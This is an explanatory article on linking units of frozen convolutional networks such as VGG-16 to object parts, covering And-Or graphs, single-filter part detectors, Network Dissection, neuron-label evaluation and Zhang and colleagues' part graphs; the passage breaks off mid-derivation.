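# Linking the units of a trained, frozen convolutional network to object parts

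## Convolutional networks, object parts and And-Or graphs

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a label, such as "sheep" or "bird", by passing it through a stack of layers whose numerical weights are learned from examples. These examples are usually labeled only with the object's name and include no information about its parts. Even so, some of the activity inside a trained network coincides with heads, legs and tails often enough that researchers have tried to describe this correspondence. One approach keeps the trained network "frozen", meaning that its weights don't change, and builds a second, readable structure that links particular activations to parts that people name. This kind of explanation is called "post-hoc" because it is built after training and sits outside the network. A common choice for the readable structure is the And-Or graph, which computer vision researchers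 developed in the 2000s for quite different image features.

### One image through one layer

VGG-16, a network that much of this work uses, has 13 convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones. Take a photograph of a sheep, resized to the 224 by 224 pixels that VGG-16 accepts. A *filter* in the first layer is a small grid of weights, three positions by three, with one set of weights for each colour. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. It then repeats this at every other position with the same weights. For filter $d$ at position $p$,

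$$x_d(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b_d+\sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{d,c}(\delta)\,y_c(p+\delta)\Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the input channels (here the three colours), $\delta$ over the nine offsets within the patch, $y$ is the input, $w$ the weights and $b$ the constant. The grid of totals for one filter and one image is a *feature map*. One position in it is a *unit*, and the number there is the unit's activation.

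The second layer does the same thing to the feature maps of the first. A first-layer unit depends on a region of 3 by 3 pixels, called its *receptive field*. A second-layer unit's receptive field is 5 by 5, and the fields keep growing with each layer. After certain layers VGG-16 also keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square, so the maps shrink and the receptive fields grow faster. In the last convolutional layer 512 filters each produce a 14 by 14 map, about 100,000 units in all. Each unit has a receptive field nearly 200 pixels wide, so its response could in principle come from almost anywhere on the sheep. However, Zhang and Zhu (2018) report in their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that the actual receptive field of an activation is smaller than the one calculated from filter sizes.

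(A warning about vocabulary. For some authors "unit" means one position in one feature map, as here; for others it means a whole filter. Zhang and Zhu use it both ways in the same survey. The difference matters, because a filter can respond anywhere in an image, whereas a unit is tied to one place.)

Why would training on object names produce responses to parts at all? The training procedure rewards only correct names, so a head detector has to earn its place by making names easier to get right. It plausibly does. Sheep stand in many positions, but a sheep's head looks much the same wherever it appears, and a filter applied at every position can find it. There is a statistical way to put this, which Zhu and Mumford (2006), in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images*, use to say what makes something a good part. Two pieces $A$ and $B$ of a signal belong together to the extent that

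$$\log_2\frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}$$

is large, that is, to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would have it. Eyes, ears and muzzle pass this test easily.

Sheep and grass also tend to appear together in images. Co-occurrence therefore does not distinguish an object's parts from its usual surroundings, and a network can learn to label sheep without distinguishing them. The argument makes responses to parts likely, but does not guarantee them. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) say only that they believe layers trained on object labels already contain representations of parts. They also allow for patterns that describe a part's surroundings, such as the neck region next to the head.

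### From part models to the And-Or graph

Researchers modelled objects as arrangements of parts long before deep networks. A *pictorial structure* is a set of parts, each with a simple model of its appearance, joined in pairs by imaginary springs. To find a face, the program looks for the positions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that minimize

$$\sum_i m_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $m_i$ is how badly part $i$ matches the image at $x_i$, and $g_{ij}$ is how far the spring between parts $i$ and $j$ has to stretch. A blurred nose in the right place can then beat a sharp nose-like blob on the forehead. The idea saw little use for years, partly because of the computation needed to match such a model to an image, the problem that *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* set out to solve.

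Springs let parts move, but they don't allow for a missing part, such as one eye of a face in profile. A model needs alternatives to handle this, and Zhu and Mumford took the idea from grammar. A grammar of English has rules that break a sentence into phrases, and several rules for building the same kind of phrase. Zhu and Mumford proposed similar rules for images and drew them as a graph with three types of node. An AND node breaks something into components, all of which must be present. An OR node lists alternatives, exactly one of which applies. Terminal nodes end the decomposition and connect the model to the image. Judea Pearl had earlier used And-Or graphs in heuristic search, for a purpose that Zhu and Mumford call very different from theirs. They credit the first explicit use in vision to *Composite Templates for Cloth Modeling and Sketching* (Chen et al., 2006), which models clothing.

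Here is a toy graph for a face:

| Node | Type | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Face | OR | front view, side view |
| Front view | AND | left eye, right eye, nose, mouth |
| Side view | AND | one eye, nose, mouth |
| Each eye | OR | open, closed |
| Mouth | OR | open, closed |

The nose, "open eye", "closed mouth" and the other eye and mouth states are terminal nodes. The front view allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 faces and the side view 2 × 2 = 4, so the graph covers 12 faces. Choosing one option at every OR node that applies to a given photograph (front view, both eyes open, mouth closed) produces the *parse graph* of that photograph, which serves as its interpretation.

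The count grows quickly with the size of the graph. Zhu and Mumford give an example with 10 AND nodes, 30 OR nodes and 81 terminal nodes that yields 531,441 configurations. They also add sideways links between nodes, which is what makes it a graph and no longer a tree. In the toy face, a link between the eyes could require them to be level, and could make a wink less likely than two open eyes. The whole thing becomes a probability model,

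$$p(pg)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\{-E(pg)\},$$

in which the energy $E$ of a parse graph $pg$ adds up a cost for each choice at an OR node, a cost for the shape and appearance of each piece, and a cost for each linked pair, while $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In a plain grammar without sideways links, learning the choices is just counting: if the mouth is open in 30 of 40 labelled faces, "open" gets probability 0.75. Because different objects share parts, Zhu and Mumford expected 20 to 100 examples per category to be enough.

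Real faces need more than the toy example, because a distant face has no visible eyes. Zhu and Mumford therefore let the decomposition stop at any level. They represent a face as a single patch at low resolution, as separate features at medium resolution, and as a sketch made of small strokes close up. Xu, Chen and Zhu took a similar approach in *A High Resolution Grammatical Model for Face Representation and Sketching*. Their model uses a learned dictionary of eyes, eyebrows, noses and mouths, and adds a layer that divides the skin into nine zones to capture marks and wrinkles.

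A node in an And-Or graph need not correspond to a *semantic part*, meaning a part that people would name, such as a wheel. In the *deformable part model*, a leading object detector before deep networks, people labelled only the box around the whole object, and the program placed a fixed number of square parts, often eight, by a heuristic search. In *Discriminatively Trained And-Or Tree Models for Object Detection* (2013), Song, Wu and colleagues replaced the fixed squares with an And-Or graph over all the ways of cutting a grid into rectangles. Even a 5 by 5 grid allowed nearly 77 million part configurations, from 224 terminal nodes and 600 AND nodes. For cars, their method reached an average precision (a standard summary of detection accuracy) of 57.1%, against 54.2% for the deformable part model. The rectangles helped detection, but nothing in the method required them to match semantic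 parts.

The weak point of image grammars was the bottom of the graph. Zhu and Mumford say the grammars of the 1960s and 1970s were long neglected mainly because programs could not reliably compute symbols from raw pixels. Their own terminal nodes were features such as edges, bars and junctions, and later And-Or graphs relied on other hand-designed edge features. A trained convolutional network offers a much richer supply of detectors, so Zhang and colleagues used units of VGG-16 as the terminal nodes.

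### Readable structure beside an unreadable network

In the graph of such a system, "side view" is a node. A person can find it, look at its children, delete one, or add a third view as a new child of "face" without changing the rest. In the network, whatever corresponds to a side view is spread over activations in many unlabeled feature maps, and altering one weight may affect the network's output for every category.

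Editing the graph doesn't change the network, though. If someone deletes "side view", the system stops finding heads in profile, but the network still classifies sheep exactly as before. A readable graph is therefore no evidence of *faithfulness*, the degree to which the graph reflects what the network computes to reach its answer. People supply the word "head" at the top of the graph, and experiments are needed to determine how the units at the bottom relate to heads.

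One could also train a network to be readable from the start, for instance by adding a training term that pushes each filter towards a single part. That yields a different network, perhaps a better one, but studying it doesn't explain what the ordinary network was doing. Explaining a frozen network does address that question, though it means working with whatever filters the network has already learned. Zhang and colleagues froze VGG-16 only after fine-tuning it, that is, training it further, to tell the animal in question from background, so their graphs describe the fine-tuned network.

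### What "head detector" might mean

If a filter in a late layer gives high values around the heads of sheep, someone who calls it a head detector could be making at least three different claims. Papers do not consistently distinguish them.

People who say that a filter represents heads might mean that it responds where heads are, or that it responds only to heads. The first is a claim about location. To check it, one collects heads and counts how many get a response in the right place. The second is a claim about selectivity. To check it, one collects responses and counts how many fall on a head. A filter can easily do better on one test than the other. For example, if a filter responds at 90 of 100 heads and also at 60 tails, it finds 90% of the heads, but only 90 of its 150 responses, or 60%, fall on one. Zhang and Zhu say that a filter in a high layer usually represents a mixture of patterns,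 and mention one that both the head and the tail of an animal may activate.

Or they might mean that the network relies on the filter, so that its response to the head contributes to the answer "sheep". Looking at where the filter responds can't establish this, because later layers may give its output almost no weight, or other filters may carry the same information. *Ablation* tests it directly by setting the filter's activations to zero, running the rest of the network, and measuring how far the score for "sheep" drops. A filter that fails on selectivity can still pass this test, since a mixed head-and-tail response may be an excellent clue to sheep.

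Zhang and Zhu describe a network trained on face attributes to predict, among other things, whether a person was wearing lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score barely changed, because the network relied on other facial features that tended to accompany lipstick in the training images. This test altered the image rather than the filters, so it doesn't show whether the network had filters that responded to mouths, though it may well have. An explanation that cited such filters as the reason for the lipstick score would have located the mouth correctly but misidentified the features the network used.

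An And-Or graph that finds heads accurately is evidence about location. It is weaker evidence about the selectivity of individual units than it looks, because the graph can combine many units that each also respond to other things, and find the head where they agree. It doesn't show whether the network relies on those units for its output.

### Scoring a predicted part

Location tests compare a method's prediction of where a part is with a box that a person drew. Zhang and colleagues use three measures.

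*Overlap of boxes*, or intersection over union, is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a detection. *Centre prediction* measures only whether the predicted part's centre lies inside the true box. *Normalized distance* is the distance between the predicted and true centres divided by the object's diagonal, which makes results comparable across photographs of different sizes. A lower distance is better.

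The three measures can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose a sheep is 400 pixels wide and 300 high, with a diagonal of 500, and its head box is 100 pixels square. If the method predicts a box of the right size 40 pixels too far to the left, the two boxes share 6,000 square pixels and cover 14,000 in total. Their overlap is 0.43, so the detection fails. The predicted centre is still inside the true box, so centre prediction counts a success. The normalized distance is 40/500, or 0.08. The fairest measure depends on the part. A bird's forehead has no clear edge, so it makes little sense to require an accurate box, and Zhang and colleagues note that for this reason evaluations more often use the two measures based on centres. However, centre prediction is also biased, because a torso fills much of the picture and even an uninformed guess at the middle will often land in it.

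In these tests, Zhang and colleagues also crop each image to the object beforehand, so the scores measure only how well a method finds the head of an animal whose position is already known.

The true boxes come from three sets of labelled images. The PASCAL-Part dataset adds part labels to the PASCAL VOC photographs, a standard collection for object detection. Zhang and colleagues used its six animal categories (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep), whose parts are harder to find because animals' bodies bend. CUB-200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which they treated as a single category, using the forehead as the head. Both sets also provide a torso or back. For a broader test, they made the ILSVRC Animal-Part set by drawing boxes around heads and front legs or feet in 30 animal categories from a 2013 ImageNet detection dataset. They scored only animals, so they did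 not test how well the method finds parts of other objects, such as wheels.

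## Testing whether single filters detect parts

The simplest way to link a frozen network to an object part is to find a single filter that detects it. If a filter in a late layer responds wherever there is a head and nowhere else, the peak of its feature map locates the head without a graph. Researchers tried this a few years before Zhang and colleagues built their And-Or graphs, and it works for some parts.

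### Picking a filter for each part of a bird

Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to tell bird species apart, which often depends on small differences in particular parts. They took a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories and didn't train it further. After the last convolutional layer and its pooling step, this network has 256 feature maps of only 36 units each, so the maps locate a beak very coarsely. To locate parts more precisely, they added up each filter's 36 activations and computed how much the sum would change if each pixel of the photograph changed slightly. This gives a *gradient map* the size of the photograph, with high values where the filter is sensitive. They fitted two clusters to the high values and took the centre of the more prominent one as the filter's location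 in that photograph.

Choosing a filter is then a matter of distance. Let $\mu_i^k$ be the location of filter $k$ in training photograph $i$, and $z_i$ the position of the beak that a person marked there. The beak detector is

$$\hat{k}=\arg\min_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mu_i^k-z_i\rVert^2,$$

the filter whose locations lie closest to the marked beaks overall. In a new photograph, the centre of that filter's gradient map serves as the predicted beak.

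On the CUB-200-2011 birds, the average normalized distance was 0.16, against 0.18 for an earlier method called part transfer. When Simon and colleagues used a network trained from scratch on the bird photographs alone, the distance rose to 0.36, so the useful filters came from ImageNet training. Adding image patches from the predicted positions raised species classification accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5%, nearly as high as the 62.7% from patches at the true positions.

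However, the list of chosen filters makes the result look less like part detection. Only five filters were chosen for the 15 labelled parts. Filter 208 was chosen for the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat and breast, and another filter for the belly and both legs. Since a filter has one location per photograph, the predicted beak and nape are always at the same point. Simon and colleagues had found a detector for the head region, and they say that the network seems to distinguish larger body parts. The formula also selects a filter for every part, even if the best one locates it badly. The filter chosen for the tail had an error of 0.33, twice the average.

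### Thirty-four parts out of 105

Simon and colleagues tested only location, so a filter that also responded to branches would not be penalized as long as its main cluster stayed on the bird. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) used a test that penalizes false alarms. Their main network was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers. They used a version pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to detect the objects in PASCAL VOC. They looked for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, including wheels, wings, bottle caps and animal parts.

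To turn a filter into a detector, they treated every local peak in its feature map as a detection and the activation there as its score. A receptive field in the fifth layer is square and covers most of the object, so it is too large a box for a part like a cat's ear. They therefore trained a small linear model for every pair of filter and part. The model predicts the position, width and height of the part's box from the coordinates of the receptive field's centre and the nine activations around the peak. A detection counts as correct if its box and a true box overlap by at least 0.4.

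They summarized each detector by its average precision (AP). To compute AP, one ranks the detections from strongest to weakest and moves down the list, recording at each step the *precision* (the fraction of detections so far that are correct) and the *recall* (the fraction of true parts found so far). AP averages the precision over the levels of recall, so a high value requires finding most of the parts with few false alarms. The best single filter in the fifth layer had a mean AP of 19.0 over the 105 parts, compared with 6.1 without the box correction.

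One filter may catch only one view of a part, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for good combinations of filters. With 256 filters there are $2^{256}$ possible subsets, too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It started from 200 random subsets of about five filters each and scored each subset by the AP of its pooled detections. Higher-scoring subsets were more likely to contribute to the next round, where the algorithm swapped filters between pairs of subsets and added or dropped filters at random. After 100 rounds the mean AP was 24.2, with about 19 filters per part, though for a person's head the search selected only one filter. Choosing the same number of filters by their individual scores gave a mean of only 18.8, because the top filters tended to detect the same view and each added its own false detections. Using all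 256 filters together gave 9.2.

| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle, body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Cow, torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| Cat, head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Person, head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cow, head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Horse, ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Person, foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Of the 105 parts, 34 "emerge", meaning that the best combination of filters in the fifth layer has an AP above 30. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this modest, given how much they had done to favour the filters. Besides correcting the boxes and searching for combinations, they cropped every image to the object, looked for cow heads only on cows, and tested on photographs that the network had seen in training. When they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's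 instances, 71 parts passed. So the fifth layer contains filters that respond at the right place for most parts, but many of these filters also respond in many other places.

Even the count of 34 may be too high. A first-layer filter of AlexNet covers 11 by 11 pixels and responds to edges or colours, so it can't recognize a bottle, yet one has an AP of 73.0 for the body of a bottle. The crop puts the bottle's body in nearly the same place every time, and the linear model learns to place a large box there. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that first-layer filters score zero on the torsos of cows and horses without the box correction. For large parts, an AP above 30 is therefore weak evidence of what the filter detects. The evidence is stronger for heads, because the best filter for a person's head goes from an AP of 6.6 in the first layer to 58.2 in the fifth.

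Fine-tuning explains only some of this. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels alone had a mean AP of 23.2 in the fifth layer, one point below the fine-tuned version. The gap was wider for VGG-16, which scored 22.1 without fine-tuning and 26.1 with it. An AlexNet trained to recognize scenes reached 18.1.

### How much the part filters matter for recognition

PASCAL-Part has no labels for a car's door handles, so a filter that detects them would look useless in the test above. To find out how many filters respond to any part, labelled or not, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked two annotators to look at the ten strongest responses of each fifth-layer filter on each kind of object. If at least seven of the ten fell on the same thing, the annotator named it. For a typical kind of object, 7% of the filters (about 18) responded to a semantic part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something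 else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. Most of the rest had no recognizable theme. One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, which is an example of the mixing that Zhang and Zhu describe.

They then removed one filter at a time to see which ones the network relied on when it scored the correct object. On average, only nine of the 256 filters stood out for each kind of object. Removing those nine together lowered the average score, originally 69.2, by 48.6, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. Of the filters that stood out, 40% responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% of those that stood out responded to pieces of parts, groups of parts or other patterns, and 18% to nothing the annotators could identify.

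Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out each part in the photographs. They found that the parts whose removal hurt recognition most tended to have a high AP (a correlation of 0.65), and concluded that the parts most useful for recognition emerge most. But larger parts both hurt recognition more when missing (0.87) and were easier to detect (0.7). With size held constant, the partial correlation between importance and AP, calculated from these three figures, is only about 0.1. Some parts are clear exceptions, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, which are fairly small but important, and which the filters detect well.

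### Network Dissection

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mostly started from a part and looked for matching filters, whereas Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from a filter and looked for the concept that fits it best. They merged several labelled image collections, including PASCAL-Part, into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts. These include 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact pixels.

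The procedure needs no training. For filter $k$, one collects its activations at every position in every image and sets a threshold $T_k$ that only the strongest 0.5% exceed. One then enlarges each feature map to the size of its image and keeps the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

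The score is the same intersection over union used to evaluate predicted boxes, except that it adds up pixels over the whole dataset before dividing. A filter counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after its highest-scoring concept.

Such a low bar needs an example. Suppose there are 100 photographs of 10,000 pixels each, a million pixels in all. The filter's strongest 0.5% then covers about 5,000 pixels. Let heads cover 20,000 pixels, and let the two regions share 1,500. The score is

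$$\frac{1{,}500}{5{,}000+20{,}000-1{,}500}\approx 0.064,$$

and if no other concept does better, the filter is a "head" detector. Yet 70% of its strongest responses lie off the heads, and they cover only 7.5% of the head pixels. Still, a region of the same size placed at random would share about 100 pixels with the heads and score 0.004, sixteen times less. A perfect filter would not get anywhere near 1 either. If all 5,000 pixels lay on heads the score would be 0.25, because the threshold fixes the size of the region in advance. The label "head" therefore means that the filter prefers heads far more than chance would predict, which is a good deal weaker than what most people would understand by a head detector.

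A filter can also be a useful detector despite a low score. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a filter in a VGG-16 trained on scenes that scored only 0.09 for aeroplanes. When they used its peak activation to distinguish ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects, the result was right 85.6% of the time (with both groups weighted equally).

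Parts are less common than objects among the labels. For an AlexNet trained on scenes, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) counts the filters whose meaning human raters could agree on. The last convolutional layer had 194 such filters out of 256, of which 114 stood for objects, 23 for textures and only 16 for parts. The first two layers had no part filters. In a later study of VGG-16, also trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues used the strongest 1% of activations, and a segmentation network drew the regions in place of people. They matched the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer to 51 different objects and 22 different parts. The number of different parts was highest two layers earlier, at 25.

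Those counts don't apply directly to a network that classifies animals. A bed is part of a bedroom, so one would expect a scene classifier to develop object detectors, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that parts emerge less under scene training. Broden's vocabulary also has more than twice as many objects as parts.

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They replaced the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information and the next layer could undo it exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This suggests that training tends to line concepts up with individual filters, although learned combinations of filters can also represent parts.

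### What the strongest activations leave out

Network Dissection uses only a filter's strongest responses, but it compares them with every labelled region, including, for a supposed head detector, any heads that the filter did not respond to strongly. Many other checks omit that comparison. Someone looks at the ten or fifteen images with the strongest activations, sees heads in all of them, and calls the filter a head detector. Bau and colleagues checked their own labels this way, showing raters 15 images per filter, and the raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

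Inspecting a filter's top images and scoring it over the whole dataset can give different results. Among the random mixtures, Zhou and colleagues found a "head detector" whose top images looked highly consistent, but which scored worse than an ordinary filter over the whole dataset. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the same discrepancy on a larger scale, with 59 of the labelled parts passing their test with ten images and only 34 passing the AP test. They suggest this is why earlier researchers, who had inspected a few strong responses, were so impressed by part detectors.

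*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter responds only to the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
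| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the active images has only the first column of numbers, where the broader label "animal" does as well as "pet". In the second column, the narrower label "dog" does as well as "pet". Only the overlap distinguishes "pet", the correct label, from both alternatives.

From this they derived two sanity checks for any score that measures how well a label fits. In the first, they delete half of the label's positive examples at random, which makes the label too narrow. In the second, they add wrong positives at random until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall both times. They tried 18 scores on vision and language models, and only five passed: intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The score based on strong activations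 alone never fell when they broadened the label. Network Dissection's formula therefore holds up better than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to support it. (Passing is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, and doesn't make a score reliable in every respect.)

### Automatic labels and their tests

Network Dissection can only label a filter with a concept that is already in Broden. Newer methods use language models to write the label, usually based on the images that activate the filter most. This removes the limit on vocabulary but brings back the problem of relying on the strongest activations, now in the labeling step. To address this, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) pairs each strongly activating image with a similar one that activates the filter only weakly, then asks a vision-language model what the first group has that the second lacks. If sheep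 on grass activate a filter strongly and empty pasture only weakly, the model is less likely to answer "grass". A filter that responds to several concepts needs more than one label. *DUNE* (2026) tries to separate these concepts, but it also starts from the strongest activations.

Testing a label without labelled images is hard. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures of what the label names, then measures how strongly the filter responds to them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests on generated images favour labels that are too narrow. If a filter responds to the heads of all animals but is labelled "sheep's head", the generated sheep will still activate it, and the test includes no other animals, such as cows, to reveal the mistake.

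The alternative is to ask people about images across the whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that doing this for every image, with three raters each, would cost about $600 per label. They cut the cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and weighing the raters' answers statistically. The weighing matters because raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 show the concept, that error rate yields about 9 correct positives and 129 false ones. They used these methods to compare popular labelling techniques on two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describes a filter as a weighted sum of concepts such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", performed best overall, ahead of recent techniques in which a language model writes the description. Single labels may be unreliable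 partly because one concept is not enough to describe a filter.

Little of this recent work tests labels for parts directly. Oikarinen and colleagues measure one activation per image, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* averages each feature map to one number before comparing images. If every photograph of a sheep includes its head, "sheep" and "sheep's head" fit the same photographs, so no score computed from whole images can distinguish the two labels. Distinguishing a part from its object still requires knowing where in the image the filter responded and where the part is, as in Network Dissection and the AP test.

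## An And-Or graph built on a frozen VGG-16

Zhang and colleagues made use of the many filters that also respond in the wrong places by limiting where they read each filter's feature map. A filter that responds to both the head and the tail of a sheep can still help locate the head if a program reads its feature map only where the head is likely to be. Their And-Or graph combines thousands of these local readings, and three labelled boxes were enough to build the graph.

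They had in mind situations like teaching a robot to grasp a cup by its handle when there is no time to label hundreds of handles. They took a VGG-16 trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned it, and froze it.

### Four layers for a sheep's head

Each part has its own graph. The last column of this table gives the average number of children per node.

| Layer | Node type | Meaning | Children |
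|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | OR | The sheep's head | 3 |
| Part template | AND | One appearance of the head, such as a white head seen from the side | 4,575.8 |
| Latent pattern | OR | A sub-part, such as a corner of the nose, or nearby context, such as the neck | 136.4 |
| Unit | Terminal | One position in one feature map | none |

People supply the top two layers. They decide which templates the head needs, draw a box around the head in a few photographs, and record which template each head belongs to. The program averages the sizes of each template's boxes and uses that size for every head it later finds with that template.

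The program finds the latent patterns itself. Each latent pattern specifies a filter's feature map and a square within it, where the program looks for the best unit. The square allows for movement, because a sheep's nose may be a little higher in one photograph than in another. The alternatives here are positions, whereas the OR node in the toy face listed an open and a closed eye. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on the same kind of graph, gives the side of the square as a third of the feature map's width, or about 75 pixels of the 224-pixel photograph.

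The patterns come from the fifth through thirteenth convolutional layers. A square contains roughly 350 units in the fifth layer, where the maps are 56 units wide, and about 25 in the last layer, where they are 14 units wide. Squares in the same map may overlap, and one filter can supply several patterns.

### From units to a head

To find a head, the program crops the photograph to the animal, runs the network once, and works upwards from the units to the top of the graph. It ends with a parse graph, which consists of one template and one unit for each of that template's patterns.

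Every unit inside a pattern's square gets a score with three terms,

$$S(u)=S^{\text{rsp}}(u)+S^{\text{loc}}(u)+S^{\text{pair}}(u).$$

The response term is $1.5\,X(u)$, where $X(u)$ is the unit's normalized activation. If the unit is not active, the term is a fixed penalty of $-4.5$.

The displacement term is

$$S^{\text{loc}}(u)=-\tfrac{1}{3}\lVert p_u-\bar p_\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $p_u$ is the unit's position in the photograph and $\bar p_\ell$ is the centre of the square for pattern $\ell$, its "ideal" position. A unit near the edge of the square therefore needs a stronger response to win.

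The third term measures agreement with neighbouring patterns:

$$S^{\text{pair}}(u)=-10\;\underset{m}{\text{mean}}\;\big\lVert (p_u-\hat p_m)-(\bar p_\ell-\bar p_m)\big\rVert.$$

The neighbours $m$ are the 15 patterns in the next layer up whose ideal positions are closest to that of $\ell$, and $\hat p_m$ is the place where the program has just found pattern $m$. If the muzzle has turned up ten pixels lower than usual, the term favours an ear that is also ten pixels lower. The program must know the neighbours' positions first, so it places the patterns of the highest convolutional layer before those of the layers beneath. (Both papers print the last bracket as $\bar p_m-\bar p_\ell$. That would penalize patterns that are all exactly in their ideal positions, so it is presumably a misprint.)

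At a latent pattern, which is an OR node, the program keeps the unit with the highest score:

$$S(\ell)=\max_{u} S(u).$$

Each pattern also has an offset $\Delta_\ell$, the displacement from its ideal position to the average centre of the labelled heads. Adding the offset to the position of the selected unit gives an estimate of where the head's centre is. At a template, which is an AND node, the program looks for the centre $p$ that best fits all these estimates:

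$$S(t)=\max_p\sum_{\ell}\Big[S(\ell)-5\min\big\{\lVert \hat p_\ell+\Delta_\ell-p\rVert^2,\;37^2\big\}\Big].$$

This resembles the springs of a pictorial structure, with every pattern attached to the head's centre. The penalty stops rising once an estimate is more than 37 pixels away, so a few badly misplaced patterns cannot pull the centre towards them. At the top node, the program chooses the template with the highest score.

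### An illustration with two patterns

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than the real one. All weights are 1, positions are steps along a single row, and the side-view template has two patterns, one for the muzzle and one for an ear. In the labelled photograph, the head's centre is at 10. The muzzle's ideal position is 7, so its offset is +3. The ear's is 12, so its offset is −2. The program places the muzzle first because the ear pattern comes from the layer below the muzzle pattern's.

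In a new photograph the candidates score as follows.

| Pattern | Position | Response | Cost of displacement | Cost of disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 7 | 5 | 0 | none | 5 |
| Muzzle | 8 | 5 | 1 | none | 4 |
| Ear | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ear | 13 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ear | 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The program puts the muzzle at position 7 and the ear at position 14. Position 14 is two steps from the ear's ideal position (a penalty of 2² = 4) and seven steps from the muzzle instead of the usual five (a penalty of 2), but the response there is strong enough to outweigh both penalties.

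The head's centre would be at 7 + 3 = 10 based on the muzzle and at 14 − 2 = 12 based on the ear. The best compromise is 11, with a spatial penalty of 1 for each pattern, so the side view scores 5 + 6 − 1 − 1 = 9. If the front-view template scores 7 on the same photograph, the program selects the side view and draws a box of that view's usual size, centred at 11.

### Learning which patterns to keep

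The program has to learn only two things about each pattern in a given layer: which filter it uses and where its square is centred. The offset follows from the centre, and the weights are the same for every animal. Zhang and colleagues choose the set of patterns $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\underset{\text{labelled images}}{\text{mean}}\Big[S(\text{part})-\lambda\lVert\hat p-p^*\rVert\Big]+\underset{\text{all images}}{\text{mean}}\sum_\ell S^{\text{unsup}}(\ell).$$

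The first half rewards a high score for the head and penalizes the distance between the predicted centre $\hat p$ and the labelled centre $p^*$. The second half needs no part labels. It uses every photograph of the animal, with

$$S^{\text{unsup}}(\ell)=5\Big[S^{\text{rsp}}+S^{\text{loc}}-0.4\lVert\Delta_\ell\rVert^2\Big].$$

A pattern does well here if it has a strong response in most photographs, that response stays near the same position, and its ideal position is close to the centre of the labelled heads. The idea is that a pattern that appears regularly across hundreds of sheep is more likely to correspond to a stable part of a sheep than one that appears in three.

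Searching all possible sets of patterns would be hopeless. Zhang and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the program picks the right template on each labelled image, and by making $\lambda$ proportional to the number of patterns. The objective for a template then becomes a sum with one score for each pattern:

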